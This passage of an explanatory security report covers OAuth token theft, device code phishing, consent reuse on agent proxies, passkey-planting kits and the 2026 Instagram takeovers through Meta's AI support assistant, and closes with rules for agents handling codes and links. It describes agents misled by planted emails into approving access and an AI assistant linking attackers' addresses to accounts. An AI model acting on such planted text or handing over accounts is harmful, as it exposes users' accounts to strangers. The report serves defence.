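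According to Graphlattice (2026), a small security vendor, the help desk often resets the user's password and closes the case while the attacker keeps using his refresh token to get new access tokens and read the mail. Whether this happens depends on the provider's rules. Google would cancel a grant that included mail, while Microsoft's table suggests that the attacker would keep his access if his program ran on a server and the user reset the password herself.

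An agent can make the same mistake in a browser where its user is logged in. Suppose she has told the agent to handle her invitations, and an email says that a meeting organiser needs access to her calendar. The agent may follow the link and click "Allow" as one more step in the task. The provider then records that the user consented, although she never saw the consent screen.

### Approving someone else's device

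Televisions and other devices without a convenient keyboard use a different OAuth flow. The television displays a short code from the provider. The user opens the provider's website on her phone, logs in, types the code and approves the connection. Meanwhile, the television checks with the provider every few seconds, and it receives its tokens once she has approved.

In device code phishing, the attacker starts this process on his own computer and sends the code to a victim, perhaps saying that she needs it to join a video call. She enters it on the provider's real website and logs in, and the attacker receives the tokens. The provider can't tell that the person who started the process and the one who finished it are strangers.

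Common security advice doesn't cover this attack well. People learn not to tell anyone their codes, but here the victim receives a code from the attacker and types it in at the correct address. An agent that follows a rule never to send codes to anyone could still connect the attacker's computer.

ERNW lists device code phishing among the methods becoming more important as second factors spread, because it gets around them. It also criticises Microsoft for still supporting the device flow, which current OAuth recommendations discourage. An organisation with no devices that need the flow can block it. These attacks are still a small share of the total. By ERNW's figures, about 97% of attacks on cloud accounts rely on passwords, for example by guessing them or trying ones stolen elsewhere.

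### Reusing one program's consent for another

Sometimes an attacker can get a grant without the user seeing a consent screen. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how this can happen on a proxy server, which sits between agents and a service such as a calendar. Many agents may connect to the proxy, but it uses the same identifier for all of them, so the calendar provider sees only the proxy.

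Suppose the user has connected her agent through the proxy. She approved the proxy on the provider's consent screen, and the provider stored a cookie in her browser so it wouldn't have to ask again. An attacker registers his own program with the proxy, using a return address he controls, and sends her a link. When she opens it, the provider recognises the proxy's identifier, finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. It sends an authorisation code to the proxy, which then issues its own code and sends that to the attacker's return address. He exchanges that code for a token and can use the proxy to read her calendar.

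This is another confused deputy attack, because the attacker gets the proxy to use the user's permission on the attacker's behalf. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker's program started the process and has the verifier.

The attack works only if the proxy uses one identifier for everyone, it lets new programs register themselves, the provider remembers consent in a cookie, and the proxy doesn't ask the user about each program separately. The Model Context Protocol's developers deprecated the usual method of self-registration in the July 2026 version, but the protocol's guidance warns that some proxies remain exposed.

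The guidance requires proxies to remove the last condition. Before sending the user to the provider, a proxy must show its own consent page with the program's name, the permissions it wants and the address that will receive the tokens. The proxy must also record approval for each program separately and reject any return address that differs from the registered one. In the example, the user would see the name of a program she had never heard of. This protects her only if she reads the page herself, because an agent that opened the attacker's link could also approve the page.

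The Model Context Protocol requires an agent's program to name the server for which it wants a token, and requires each server to refuse tokens issued for any other. A thief who steals a token from a calendar server therefore can't use it to open the user's files on another server.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

In the largest known theft of an AI product's OAuth tokens, attackers stole tokens from Salesloft's Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. They did this without tricking a user or an agent. Many of the businesses had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) in threat intelligence at Google, reports that the attackers used the tokens from 8 to 18 August 2025 to copy large amounts of data from these businesses'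 Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June and downloaded material from its code repositories. They then entered Drift's Amazon cloud servers and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account or why the tokens were on those servers.

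The web services company Cloudflare, one of the customers, published an unusually detailed account. The attackers entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days studying how it was organised. On 17 August they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the copying job. Cloudflare (2025) used other logs to reconstruct what they had done.

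The attackers were mainly looking for more credentials. Google found that they had searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to Amazon and Snowflake, a data storage company. People often paste such secrets into support requests. Cloudflare found 104 tokens for its services in its stolen support cases, replaced them all, and saw no sign of misuse. In terms of the account access graph, Drift's tokens gave access to Salesforce, and the text in Salesforce could have given access to many other accounts.

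Cutting off the attackers took several steps:

- On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Cloudflare didn't learn that the attack had affected it until 23 August.
- Salesloft had said that customers without the Salesforce connection were safe. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google cancelled those tokens and turned off the connection.
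- Salesloft replaced the client keys that Drift used for OAuth, which made the affected tokens useless. Customers who had connected services with API keys had to cancel those keys themselves.
- Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

The security company SpecterOps argues in *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) that customers probably saw Drift as just another approved app, when their Salesforce data had become only as safe as Salesloft's cloud servers. The same is true for anyone who connects an agent that keeps its tokens on its maker's servers. A thief who steals those tokens from the maker can get into the user's account even if she has a strong password, uses a passkey and has never approved a malicious program.

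### How one employee's grant led into Vercel

A similar theft in 2026 started with one person's grant to an AI agent. Context AI offered an office suite in which agents could act in a user's other applications. In March it found an intruder in its Amazon servers, hired investigators and closed the product. A month later, after hearing from the web hosting company Vercel, it concluded that the intruder had probably stolen some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown.

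One of those users worked at Vercel. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), this employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings appeared to have permitted. The grant exposed Vercel's systems to Context AI, even though Vercel wasn't a customer.

Vercel (2026) confirms that the attack began at Context AI. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and then Vercel's internal systems. There the attacker decrypted settings that some customers had stored without marking them as sensitive, which can include passwords and API keys. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, after about six months.

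Neither company explains how the attacker got from a token to control of the employee's Google account, which an OAuth grant doesn't normally provide. Context AI shut down the servers where the attacker had found the tokens, but he already had copies.

### Passkeys that an intruder adds

Passkeys protect well against fake login pages, but an intruder who gets into an account in some other way can add their own passkey. Abnormal AI's *iAuthFlow v2 Enrolls Google Passkeys That Survive Password Resets* (2026) describes a toolkit that automates this. The toolkit appeared on a Russian-language crime forum at a base price of $10,000.

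The victim sees an imitation of Google's login page. The toolkit copies what she types into Google's real login page, which is open in a browser on the attacker's server, and shows her Google's replies. Once she enters her password and the code from her authenticator app, the attacker's browser is logged in. While she sees a message that Google is processing her verification, the toolkit opens her security settings and creates a passkey. This took six seconds in the seller's recorded demonstration.

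The account owner in the demonstration then changed the password, which ended the attacker's session. When Google next asked the attacker to log in, he chose "Try another way", used his passkey and got back into the mailbox. This worked because a passkey is a separate way to log in and stays on the account until someone removes it.

The account in the demonstration already had a passkey, which would have defeated the fake page. But Google also accepted a code from the app, and the victim used that. This fits Büttner and Gruschka's argument that an account is only as strong as its weakest way in.

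Abnormal AI, which sells protection against such attacks, did not run the toolkit or reproduce the result. Its evidence is a criminal's sales video, recorded on a test account. But passkeys do survive a password change, and other attackers are also trying to register their own on victims' accounts. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* describes a phishing kit that imitates Microsoft's passkey registration process. Okta thinks the attackers, who phone their victims, use it to get people to approve a passkey that the attacker is registering.

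A misled agent would be less useful to an attacker for adding a passkey, because a passkey created in the user's browser would normally be stored on the user's device, not the attacker's. The agent could more easily add the attacker's email address as a recovery address, which also survives a password change.

### The order of clean-up

Someone whose account has been taken over needs to remove every way the intruder may have of getting in, because the intruder may be able to use any that remains to restore the others. The order also matters. Most people change the password first, but an intruder who has added a recovery address can then use it to request a reset link and set another password.

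Before starting, the user should disconnect her agent and work from a device she trusts. If a planted email misled the agent, the email may still be in the mailbox, and the agent could obey it again. She can then take the steps in this order:

1. **Sessions.** Log out every other browser and device. An intruder who is still logged in can reverse each later step as she takes it.
2. **Grants.** Withdraw the permissions of every program she doesn't recognise, and of the agent. A program that can read her mail could receive the codes and links that the next steps produce.
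3. **Authenticators.** Delete unfamiliar passkeys, security keys and authenticator apps, and replace saved recovery codes, which the intruder may have copied.
4. **Recovery addresses.** Remove any email address or phone number that isn't hers. In a mail account, she should also look for rules that forward or hide messages, and for other people with access to the mailbox. Abnormal AI includes these in its own clean-up list.
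5. **Password.** Choose a new one, log out all other sessions again, and check the earlier lists once more.

With this order, an intruder who knows the old password can log in again while she is still working through the list, so she should finish it in one sitting. If she knows that he has the password, she should change it at the start as well as at the end. A company can prevent this by suspending the account until it has finished the list. Microsoft's instructions for administrators include disabling the account and its devices.

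The second check in step 5 also accounts for delays in revocation. In ERNW's tests, Microsoft's mail service accepted revoked tokens for about five minutes, long enough for an intruder to read a reset link that arrived during that time.

If the intruder entered several accounts, the user should clean up her mailbox and password manager before her shop account, because he could use either one to get back into the shop account. She should then replace any passwords or keys he could have read in those accounts. Vercel warned its customers that deleting their accounts would not be enough, because the stolen secrets could still give access to other systems.

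### Which defences help when the agent is misled

Several defences work well against a thief who uses a stolen token from his own computer. They do little when an attacker misleads an agent into doing what he wants, because the agent is using a valid token from its usual location.

| Defence | Against someone who steals the tokens | Against an attacker who misleads the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Limits what he can do | Limits what the agent can do for him |
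| Short lifetime | Ends his access sooner, if the refresh token is short-lived too | Little help, because one task may be enough |
| Token bound to a key | Stops him, unless he also has the key | No help, because the agent's program has the key |
| Administrator approval | Reduces the number of companies that hold tokens | Stops the agent from connecting unapproved programs |
| Revocation | Ends his access once someone notices | Ends the agent's access once someone notices |

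A provider can bind a token to a cryptographic key by recording in the token which key belongs to the program. The program signs each request with that key, and the service refuses requests without a valid signature, so a copied token is useless without the key. Attackers who find the key on the same server as the tokens, as they might have at Drift, can use both, so the key is safer in hardware it can't be copied from. Microsoft's version, Token Protection, ties tokens to a device. ERNW bypassed part of it, in the configuration Microsoft recommends, by making a program claim to run on a different type of device.

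Restricting the IP addresses that can use a token has a similar effect and is easier to add. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of addresses, and that they should treat any other use of its tokens as suspicious. Customers who had already enforced that list in Salesforce would probably have blocked the attackers, who connected from other addresses. The restriction would not have stopped an attacker who manipulated Drift itself, because the requests would have come from a listed address.

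Short token lifetimes help less than one might expect. The attackers copied Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, well within the hour that access tokens commonly last. A short-lived refresh token would have shortened the ten-day campaign, but agents that work unattended would then have to ask their users for consent more often, and people who see the same request repeatedly tend to approve it without reading it.

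Revocation depends on someone noticing that something is wrong. The attackers had used Drift's tokens for at least ten days before Salesloft cancelled them, and specialists were looking for the attackers soon afterwards. A private user whose agent quietly shares her calendar may never find out. Tokens that name the agent as well as the user would at least let a service show her which requests came from the agent.

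If Vercel had required administrator approval, the employee could not have granted a new program such broad access alone. This requirement also applies when an agent clicks "Allow" for a malicious program. But a private user has no administrator, and tokens can still be stolen from an approved program, as they were from Drift.

Granting a narrow scope is the only one of these defences that limits the damage from the start in both situations. How narrow a grant can be depends on the provider, and ERNW criticises Microsoft for permissions that are still too broad. A narrow grant also doesn't restrict access the agent has by other means, such as a browser where the user is logged in to her mail.

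## AI support agents that carry out account recovery

If a service lets an AI assistant reset passwords or change contact addresses, users can lose their accounts through it even if they have never used an AI agent. People who ask such an assistant for help can't log in, or pretend they can't, so the service needs another way to tell owners from impostors. In the spring of 2026, attackers used Meta's assistant to get into as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts without needing access to the owners' mailboxes, phones or tokens.

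### The Instagram takeovers

In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta admitted that its support "hasn't always met expectations" and described changes to account recovery. Its systems had become better at recognising a user's usual device and location, and users could record a selfie video to help prove who they were. Meta was also testing an AI support assistant on Facebook.

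Meta launched the assistant on Facebook and Instagram in March and said that it typically responded in under five seconds (Meta, 2026). On Facebook, the assistant could already carry out some requests, including password resets, and Meta planned the same for Instagram. Meta had also begun using it to help people who were locked out of their accounts on either service, starting with some cases in the United States and Canada.

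According to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach dates from 17 April. Hackers may have known about the weakness earlier. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) repeats a report that they had discussed it on the messaging service Telegram since March. On 31 May, instructions began to spread more widely there. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, describes a video by pro-Iranian hackers that showed these steps:

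1. The attacker used a VPN, which disguises a computer's location, to appear to be in or near the owner's home town.
2. He requested a password reset for her account and chose to chat with the assistant.
3. He asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address, which was his own.
4. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address.
5. He used the code to set a new password.

In another video, described in 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the message began "Just link my new email address", gave the username and the attacker's address, and ended with a thank-you. Meta sometimes also asked for a selfie, and attackers used AI to get past that check, according to MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026).

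The stolen accounts included those of the cosmetics retailer Sephora, a senior US Space Force official and the Obama White House, which had not posted since 2017. The hackers also took short usernames, which they could resell.

Meta discovered the attacks on 31 May and wrote to state attorneys general on 5 June. Nebraska published its copy of the letter, *Incident Notification* (2026). Meta wrote that on 31 May it had disabled the tool and cancelled every reset link the tool had sent through the faulty process. It then blocked access to the affected accounts until their owners passed a security check, and told the owners to reset their passwords. It promised to repair the tool before relaunching it and to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms. The Maine listing dates the notices to users 19 June, almost three weeks after Meta discovered the attacks.

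Meta gave 20,225 as an upper limit on the number of people who had lost control of their accounts, though some news reports gave it as a minimum. Meta counted users whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered. The real owners may have done some of those resets.

It is less clear when the attacks stopped. Meta said on 1 June that it had fixed the problem. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026) reported that the next day, more users said they had lost their accounts and hackers claimed that the method still worked. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reported that some developers claimed Meta had removed only the button for the tool, and that programs could still send it requests. Meta's letter contradicts that claim. Some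 of the later reports may have come from people who were late to notice an earlier takeover, or who mistook Meta's forced password reset for an attack.

### A persuaded chatbot or a missing check

Early reports said that hackers had talked a chatbot into giving them access. On 3 June, Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) reported that experts saw the attack as prompt injection. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift said that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

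Two days later, Meta gave a different explanation, writing in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" but that a bug in a separate code path kept the system from checking the email address. The system should have rejected any address that didn't match the one on the account, but it sent the reset link there instead. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself" (*Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*).

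The published request supports this explanation, though Meta had a reason to prefer it, since it was spending heavily on AI and its shares had fallen more than 5% after the news. The attacker planted no hidden instructions and invented no elaborate pretext, and Willison (2026) thought the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection. The assistant apparently passed on an ordinary request that other software should have refused. A web form with the same missing check would have been just as easy to abuse.

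In its letter, Meta describes a reset link sent to an address that didn't belong to the account, but does not mention linking a new address to the account, which the videos show the assistant being asked to do. If the assistant could link an address for someone who hadn't logged in, comparing the reset address with those on the account would not be enough, because an attacker could link his own address first and then pass the comparison.

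The phrase "functioned as intended" also implies that Meta meant to let a stranger type in the address for a reset link and relied on one later check to catch a wrong address. Westnedge's criticism therefore holds even if nobody manipulated the model.

### Accounts with two-factor authentication

Reports conflict on whether two-factor authentication protected accounts. MacRumors wrote that the attack appeared to bypass it in some cases, and Android Authority also reported a bypass. Meta said that attackers who reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. The hackers who published the video also said their method failed on every account with a second factor. On 10 June, Engadget corrected its article to say that attackers had sent password resets to such accounts but had not taken them over.

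The evidence favours Meta here, since the hackers had no obvious reason to understate what their method could do. The conflict may have arisen because a reset can do harm even when the attacker can't log in. If he changes the password, the owner's old one stops working, which looks to her much like a takeover. The security researcher Jane Wong found that someone had changed her Instagram password, and needed five to ten minutes to get her account back.

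Meta's figure of 20,225 counts only accounts without a second factor, so it would not include any accounts where attackers got past one.

### NIST's recovery rules

NIST's rules for federal services don't bind Instagram, but they show what a careful recovery process would have required. They allow the methods described earlier (a saved code, a code sent to an address on file, a code sent to a trusted contact, and a repeat of the identity check). A service may also add its own method, such as a conversation with a support agent, if it first analyses the risks and documents the result. If the service never checked who the user was, as with most social media accounts, she must still present one of the three kinds of code, so a conversation alone is not enough.

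A saved code must contain at least 64 random bits, and the service must replace it after use. An issued code needs at least six random digits. Besides the time limits given earlier for email and text messages, NIST allows 21 days for a code posted to an address in the contiguous United States and 30 days for one posted elsewhere. A code sent to a trusted contact can stay valid 24 hours longer than usual to give the contact time to pass it on. The service must also limit the number of guesses.

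How much evidence the user needs depends on the strongest login her account supports, which NIST calls its authenticator assurance level, or AAL.

| Account | What recovery requires |
|---|---|
| AAL1, which a single factor such as a password can open | One code, by any of the three methods |
| AAL2, which requires two factors | Two codes obtained by different methods, or one code and an authenticator the user still has, or a repeat of the identity check if there was one |
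| AAL3, which requires a key that nobody can copy from its device | The same as AAL2, unless the service checked her identity at the highest level, in person. Then she must match the biometric record made at that meeting |

After a recovery, the service must send a notice to every email address, phone number and app on file for notices, and tell the user how to object if she didn't request the recovery. It must let her register at least two places to receive notices. At Authenticator Assurance Level 3 (AAL3), it must also send a notice by post.

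Only some of these rules would have helped at Instagram.

| NIST rule | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| Send the code to a recovery address on file | Stops it, because the attacker receives nothing |
| Send a confirmation code to any new recovery address | None by itself, because the attacker can read his own mail |
| Make codes expire and limit guesses | None, because he has the right code within minutes |
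| Require a second code or an authenticator at AAL2 | Would stop it on accounts with two factors, but the accounts he could enter had only one |
| Notify every address on file | Doesn't prevent the reset, but warns the owner |

The first rule would have been enough to stop the attack, because NIST lets the person choose which address receives the code only from those the user has already set up. The second rule is easy to mistake for a defence, but when the attacker typed back the code the assistant had sent him, he proved only that he could read mail at the address he had just supplied.

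Notices might have shortened the attack, which went on for more than six weeks before Meta discovered it. With a clear way to object, some early victims could have raised the alarm. But a notice has to go to the addresses that were on file before the recovery, or an attacker who has added his own address could be the only person to receive it.

### Separating the assistant from the decision

"Don't wire your support bot up to allow one-shot account takeovers!" was Willison's advice. A service can follow it and still let an assistant handle the conversation, by dividing recovery into four steps:

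1. **The assistant collects the request.** It finds out what has gone wrong and passes on two things, the username and the kind of help the person wants. It can't pass on an address for the reset link.
2. **Separate code checks ownership and fixes the destination.** This code looks up the addresses on file and sends the link to one of them. If the account has a second factor, the code requires that too. The assistant learns only that a message has gone out, and perhaps a partly hidden version of the address.
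3. **The service notifies the owner.** It sends a warning to every address that was on file before the request, and to any phone or browser where she is still logged in. The warning includes a way to cancel.
4. **A delay limits the new holder.** For some days, whoever has recovered the account can't change its contact addresses, remove other authenticators, give up the username or read old private messages.

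One way to test such a design is to suppose that an attacker controls every word the assistant produces. In the four-step design, the attacker could make the service send reset messages to the real owner. That would be a nuisance, like the flood of messages that X users received in September, but it wouldn't give the attacker access to the account. In the process Meta described, the attacker could choose the address used for the reset, and one faulty check was enough to give the attacker access.

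Separate code doesn't guarantee safety, because Meta's bug was in separate code. Step 1 therefore matters as much as step 2. If the recovery software never accepts an address from the conversation, no comparison is needed, so a programmer can't forget to include one. The rule also has to apply wherever a request can enter, including requests from other programs. Otherwise, removing a button would only hide the weakness. A tester could have found Instagram's bug by asking for a reset to an unknown address and checking whether the system refused.

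Changing the contact address needs a stricter process than resetting a password, because the new address will receive every later reset link. NIST expects users to log in before they update the addresses where they receive notices. A user who has lost both her password and access to her old address can't do that, so the assistant should hand off her request to a slower process.

The last two steps matter most when the first two fail. NIST sets no minimum delay and says only that recovery "may involve extended waiting times". Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues observed a 48-hour wait at Google, so a large service can use a delay. A delay seems unnecessary when the owner has used an address on file and a second factor. It is more useful when the evidence is weak, such as when someone with an unfamiliar device offers only a selfie.

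Notices and delays don't protect everyone. Mail sent to a dormant account, like the Obama White House's, may go unread, and a long wait achieves nothing if no one objects. A notice on a phone where the owner is already logged in is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the mailbox or on an agent that might archive the warning.

*Lost & Found* (Rao, Sonkeri and colleagues, 2025) examined account recovery at 22 popular websites and found at least one security weakness at each. Some sites let old sessions continue after a recovery, skipped the second factor, accepted a reset link for a week, or sent no alert when security settings changed. The sample left out sites that require a real-life identity, so the results provide little evidence about banks.

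The researchers recommend that services always require two factors for recovery, alert the owner when someone starts it, and end all sessions when it succeeds. Ending all sessions logs out any intruder and is hard for the owner to miss, but it also logs out the owner when an intruder is the one recovering the account. If recovery includes a delay, the service could keep existing sessions open until the delay ends so that the owner can still cancel, but block all of those sessions from changing security settings.

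### Owners who have lost everything

Sending reset links only to addresses on file causes no problem for an owner who can still read her email, but one who has changed jobs, lost her phone and forgotten her password may never get back into her account. The loss can be serious because people use these accounts to run businesses, keep in touch with relatives and log in to other services.

Meta's users had complained about this long before the Instagram breach. Sara Isgur's *Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that Meta "does nothing" for people who lose accounts to hackers, because it cut its support staff in the layoffs of late 2022 and early 2023. It cites a letter from state attorneys general saying that complaints of account takeover had risen by 270% to 740% within a year. According to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Hit With Class Action Over Spate of Hacked Accounts* (2024), the suit concerns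 tens of thousands of Facebook accounts that hackers used to post offensive content and ask the owners' friends for money or favours. These are allegations. No lawsuit or official inquiry over the breach itself appears to have become public.

The assistant was supposed to help such people, but some of the breach's victims couldn't use it to recover their accounts and found no way to reach a human. There is little evidence that automation helps honest owners. In December 2025, Meta reported that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada had risen by more than 30% that year, in relative terms. A 30% relative increase could mean a rise from 20% to 26% or from 60% to 78%. The figure also predates the assistant's launch on Instagram, so it can't be used to measure the assistant's effect.

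Rao and colleagues describe what a service can do when an account has no working recovery method. It may refuse to help, which leaves an abandoned account and an unhappy user. It may ask a member of staff to decide, which is expensive, hard to do for millions of users, and may require people to reveal their real identities. Or it may rely on weaker evidence, such as a familiar device, which someone with access to that device can exploit. The tests excluded cases that needed human help, so they didn't measure how often staff decide correctly. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers can trick human support staff into giving them access, just as they can trick chatbots.

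A selfie check like Instagram's is useful evidence only if the service has a reliable record of the user's face. A bank that checked a customer's passport has one, but a social network may have only photographs that anyone can download, and an attacker can use those to make a fake video. A shop may have no picture of the customer.

In his guide for IDPro, an association for people who work on digital identity, Saxe describes a bank that restores access after checking a customer's identity documents at a branch. He accepts that fraud is still possible but says it is much harder to commit on a large scale than an online attack. Under such a system, an attacker who could take over thousands of Instagram accounts online would have had to visit a branch for each one. Few online services have branches, and a visit would be too much to ask of someone who just wants to recover holiday photographs.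 But a service could offer a similar check through a partner for valuable accounts, and a slow review by staff for the rest.

An owner whose account is being used to cheat her friends needs the intruder stopped quickly, even if proving her identity takes weeks. The service can treat freezing the account and returning it to her as separate requests. NIST asks for only one factor to report a stolen authenticator, but more to recover an AAL2 account. It also considers leaving a compromised authenticator active usually worse than cancelling one by mistake. A service could therefore let its AI support agent freeze an account on weaker evidence than it requires to hand the account over.

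A freeze can also be abused, for example by a competitor who wants to close a shop's account during a sale. Rao and colleagues found that repeated recovery requests can similarly make a service lock out the real owner. A short freeze that the owner can lift with her usual login would limit that harm. An owner who has lost her login could not lift the freeze, but it would still keep the intruder from using the account while staff examine her claim.

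Services can help users most easily before anything goes wrong. Rao and colleagues advise services to have new users set up at least two verified recovery methods of different kinds, since someone may need recovery soon after signing up. NIST also wants services to remind users every year to review their trusted contacts. A recovery code on paper helps too, unless the service also requires a second factor that the user no longer has.

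## What an agent should do with codes, links and permission requests

Agents would still encounter codes, links and permission requests in ordinary work even if every service repaired its recovery process. Developers need to give an agent a rule for which ones to accept. Refusing them all would prevent it from booking a hotel on a site that emails a code at every login, but an agent that accepted them all would complete any password reset a stranger started.

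### Four questions

Before an agent uses a secret or approves a request, it can ask four questions:

1. **Did the user's current request start this?** A login code passes if it arrives seconds after the agent submitted a login form for her booking. A demand in an email fails, however official it looks. So does a step the agent thought of itself. If she asks for groceries and the saved password doesn't work, her request covers shopping but not a password reset.
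2. **Where will the secret be entered?** It should go only to the service that issued it, at an address that the user or her password manager has stored. For a permission request, the agent should check which program will receive the access.
3. **What does it unlock?** The answer includes whatever the account leads to. A code for a mailbox may open dozens of other accounts.
4. **Can the user undo the result?** She can usually cancel a hotel room. She may not be able to undo a change of recovery address, because whoever controls the new address can lock her out first.

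If the user didn't start the process, or a code or link would go to the wrong place, the agent should refuse and tell her. Otherwise, the agent can proceed if the step gives it only what the task requires and the user can easily undo the step. It should ask her first if the step creates lasting access that she could later withdraw. If the step changes who can get into the account, she should carry it out herself, so that a mistaken or manipulated agent can't alter the details after she agrees.

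| What the agent meets | Did her request start it? | Where it goes | What it unlocks | Can she undo it? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login code | Yes | The login page that asked for it | One session | Yes, by logging out | Proceed |
| Reset link she didn't request | No | The service's reset page | The whole account | Not easily | Refuse and report |
| Recovery code | Yes | The service's recovery page | The whole account | Not easily | Hand over |
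| OAuth consent screen | Yes | The program named on the screen | Everything in the scope | She can withdraw the grant but not the data already copied | Ask, or hand over if the scope includes mail |
| New authenticator | Yes | The account's security settings | Another way to log in, which survives a password change | Only if she notices and can still log in | Hand over |
| Change of recovery address | Yes | The account's security settings | Every later reset link | Only if she notices and can still log in | Hand over |

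If the answer in the second column is no, the agent should refuse and report. A login code for a mailbox or password manager is also an exception to its row. The agent should hand that login over to the user, because access to either one can open many other accounts.

The rule's first question is a weakness because answering it requires the agent to tell the user's words from planted text, and prompt injection works by confusing the two. Software outside the model should therefore do as much of the checking as it can. It can record which site the agent was logging in to and when, compare web addresses, and block known security pages. OpenAI's guide for developers of browser agents likewise says that instructions to the model "complement these controls but do not replace them".

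### Three cases

Suppose the customer asks her agent to book a hotel room on a site where she has an account. The agent logs in with her saved password, and the site emails a six-digit code. The agent can enter the code and carry on with the booking because her request started the login, the code arrived just after the agent submitted the form, the page is at the address saved with her password, and the code opens only one session.

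An agent should read the whole message that contains a code, because many services use six-digit codes for logins, payments and account changes. If the email says that the code confirms a new email address, the agent is doing something other than logging in and should stop. If two codes arrive when it expected one, somebody else may be trying to get in, and the agent should tell the user. The agent also needs the user's agreement before it uses a code that authorises a payment, which it doesn't need for the login code.

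Suppose the agent is sorting her mail and finds a reset link from her shop. She asked it to sort mail, which doesn't cover opening the link, so it can stop at the first question. It should leave the message in the inbox and tell her which service sent it and when, without copying the link into the conversation. It shouldn't click "This wasn't me" either, since the email may be fake and the button may lead to a phishing page. If she requested the reset on her phone a minute earlier, she can open the link herself. If fifty such messages arrive, one report with a count is enough.

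In the third case, she fails to log in to the shop and tells her agent, "just reset it for me". Her request started this reset, so the agent can go to the shop's saved address, submit the reset form, find the email and check that its link leads to the shop. She then opens the link and sets the new password, ideally one generated by her password manager. This takes her a minute or so and keeps the new password out of the conversation.

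The agent should hand the step over to the user even when she has explicitly requested it, because she may have meant a different account from the one the agent picked, or someone else may have sent the message. In Okta's test of OpenClaw, the attacker gave orders through the Telegram account that the user normally used to control her agent, so he could have typed the same request. If the handover takes place on the user's own computer instead of in the chat, an attacker needs access to that computer as well as to her Telegram account.

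OpenAI's guide requires the user to take over for the final step of changing a password, but Android Authority reported in August 2026 that Chrome could already change compromised passwords by itself on supported websites. It also reported that Google was testing a version in which Gemini replaces weak and reused passwords. That version got stuck while signing in when the reporter tried it. Chrome's feature is less risky than an emailed reset in one respect, because it starts from a saved password that still works, whereas a reset requires only access to the mailbox.

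### What developers prescribe

OpenAI's guide divides actions into three levels. At the strictest level, the user must take over, for example to change a password or get past a browser's security warning. At the middle level, the agent asks immediately before it acts, for example before it changes account permissions or creates an API key. At the lowest level, permission in the original request is enough, which covers logging in to a site the user asked to visit. OpenAI's *Computer use* had the same levels in June 2026.

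OpenAI treats one-time codes more strictly than logins in general. It counts them as sensitive data, so the agent must ask before typing one unless the user has already approved that specific use. In the hotel example, a request to book a room would cover the login but perhaps not the code. A developer who follows the guide would have to get the user's permission for both at the start, or let the agent interrupt the user once. OpenAI also treats visiting a web address that contains sensitive data as sending that data. A reset link contains a secret token, so on a natural reading the agent needs approval to open one.

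Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* set rules for finished products. The table compares them with OpenAI's guide and OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT's cloud browser.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic, Claude in Chrome | Google, Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login page | The cloud browser pauses and the user signs in through a separate form | Ask before entering sensitive data, or never enter it, depending on the page | Ask before signing in with a saved password; in a remote browser, the user signs in |
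| Saved passwords | The cloud browser can't use those in the user's own browser | 1Password can fill them in after she approves | Google Password Manager can fill them in after she gives permission for the site |
| One-time code | Ask, unless she has approved that use | No separate rule; same as other sensitive data | Not mentioned |
| Granting access to an account | Ask at that moment | Ask, whatever the permission mode | Not mentioned |
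| Creating an account | No separate rule | Prohibited | The user takes over |
| Changing a password | The user does the final step | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in the auto browse guide |

Anthropic's entry for login pages reflects a conflict between two of its help pages. Under the permissions guide, Claude may enter potentially sensitive information with the user's explicit permission, but the safety page lists "inputting sensitive data" among the things Claude is prohibited from doing. A user can't tell from these pages whether Claude would type a login code if she told it to.

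The permissions guide is also unclear about whether Claude asks before approving an OAuth consent screen in the most permissive mode, "Skip all approvals". According to the guide, Claude doesn't pause to ask in this mode and nothing checks its actions automatically, but granting authorisations requires explicit permission "regardless of your permission mode". The default in Claude's newer side panel is a middle mode, in which Claude reviews each action for safety and asks only when needed.

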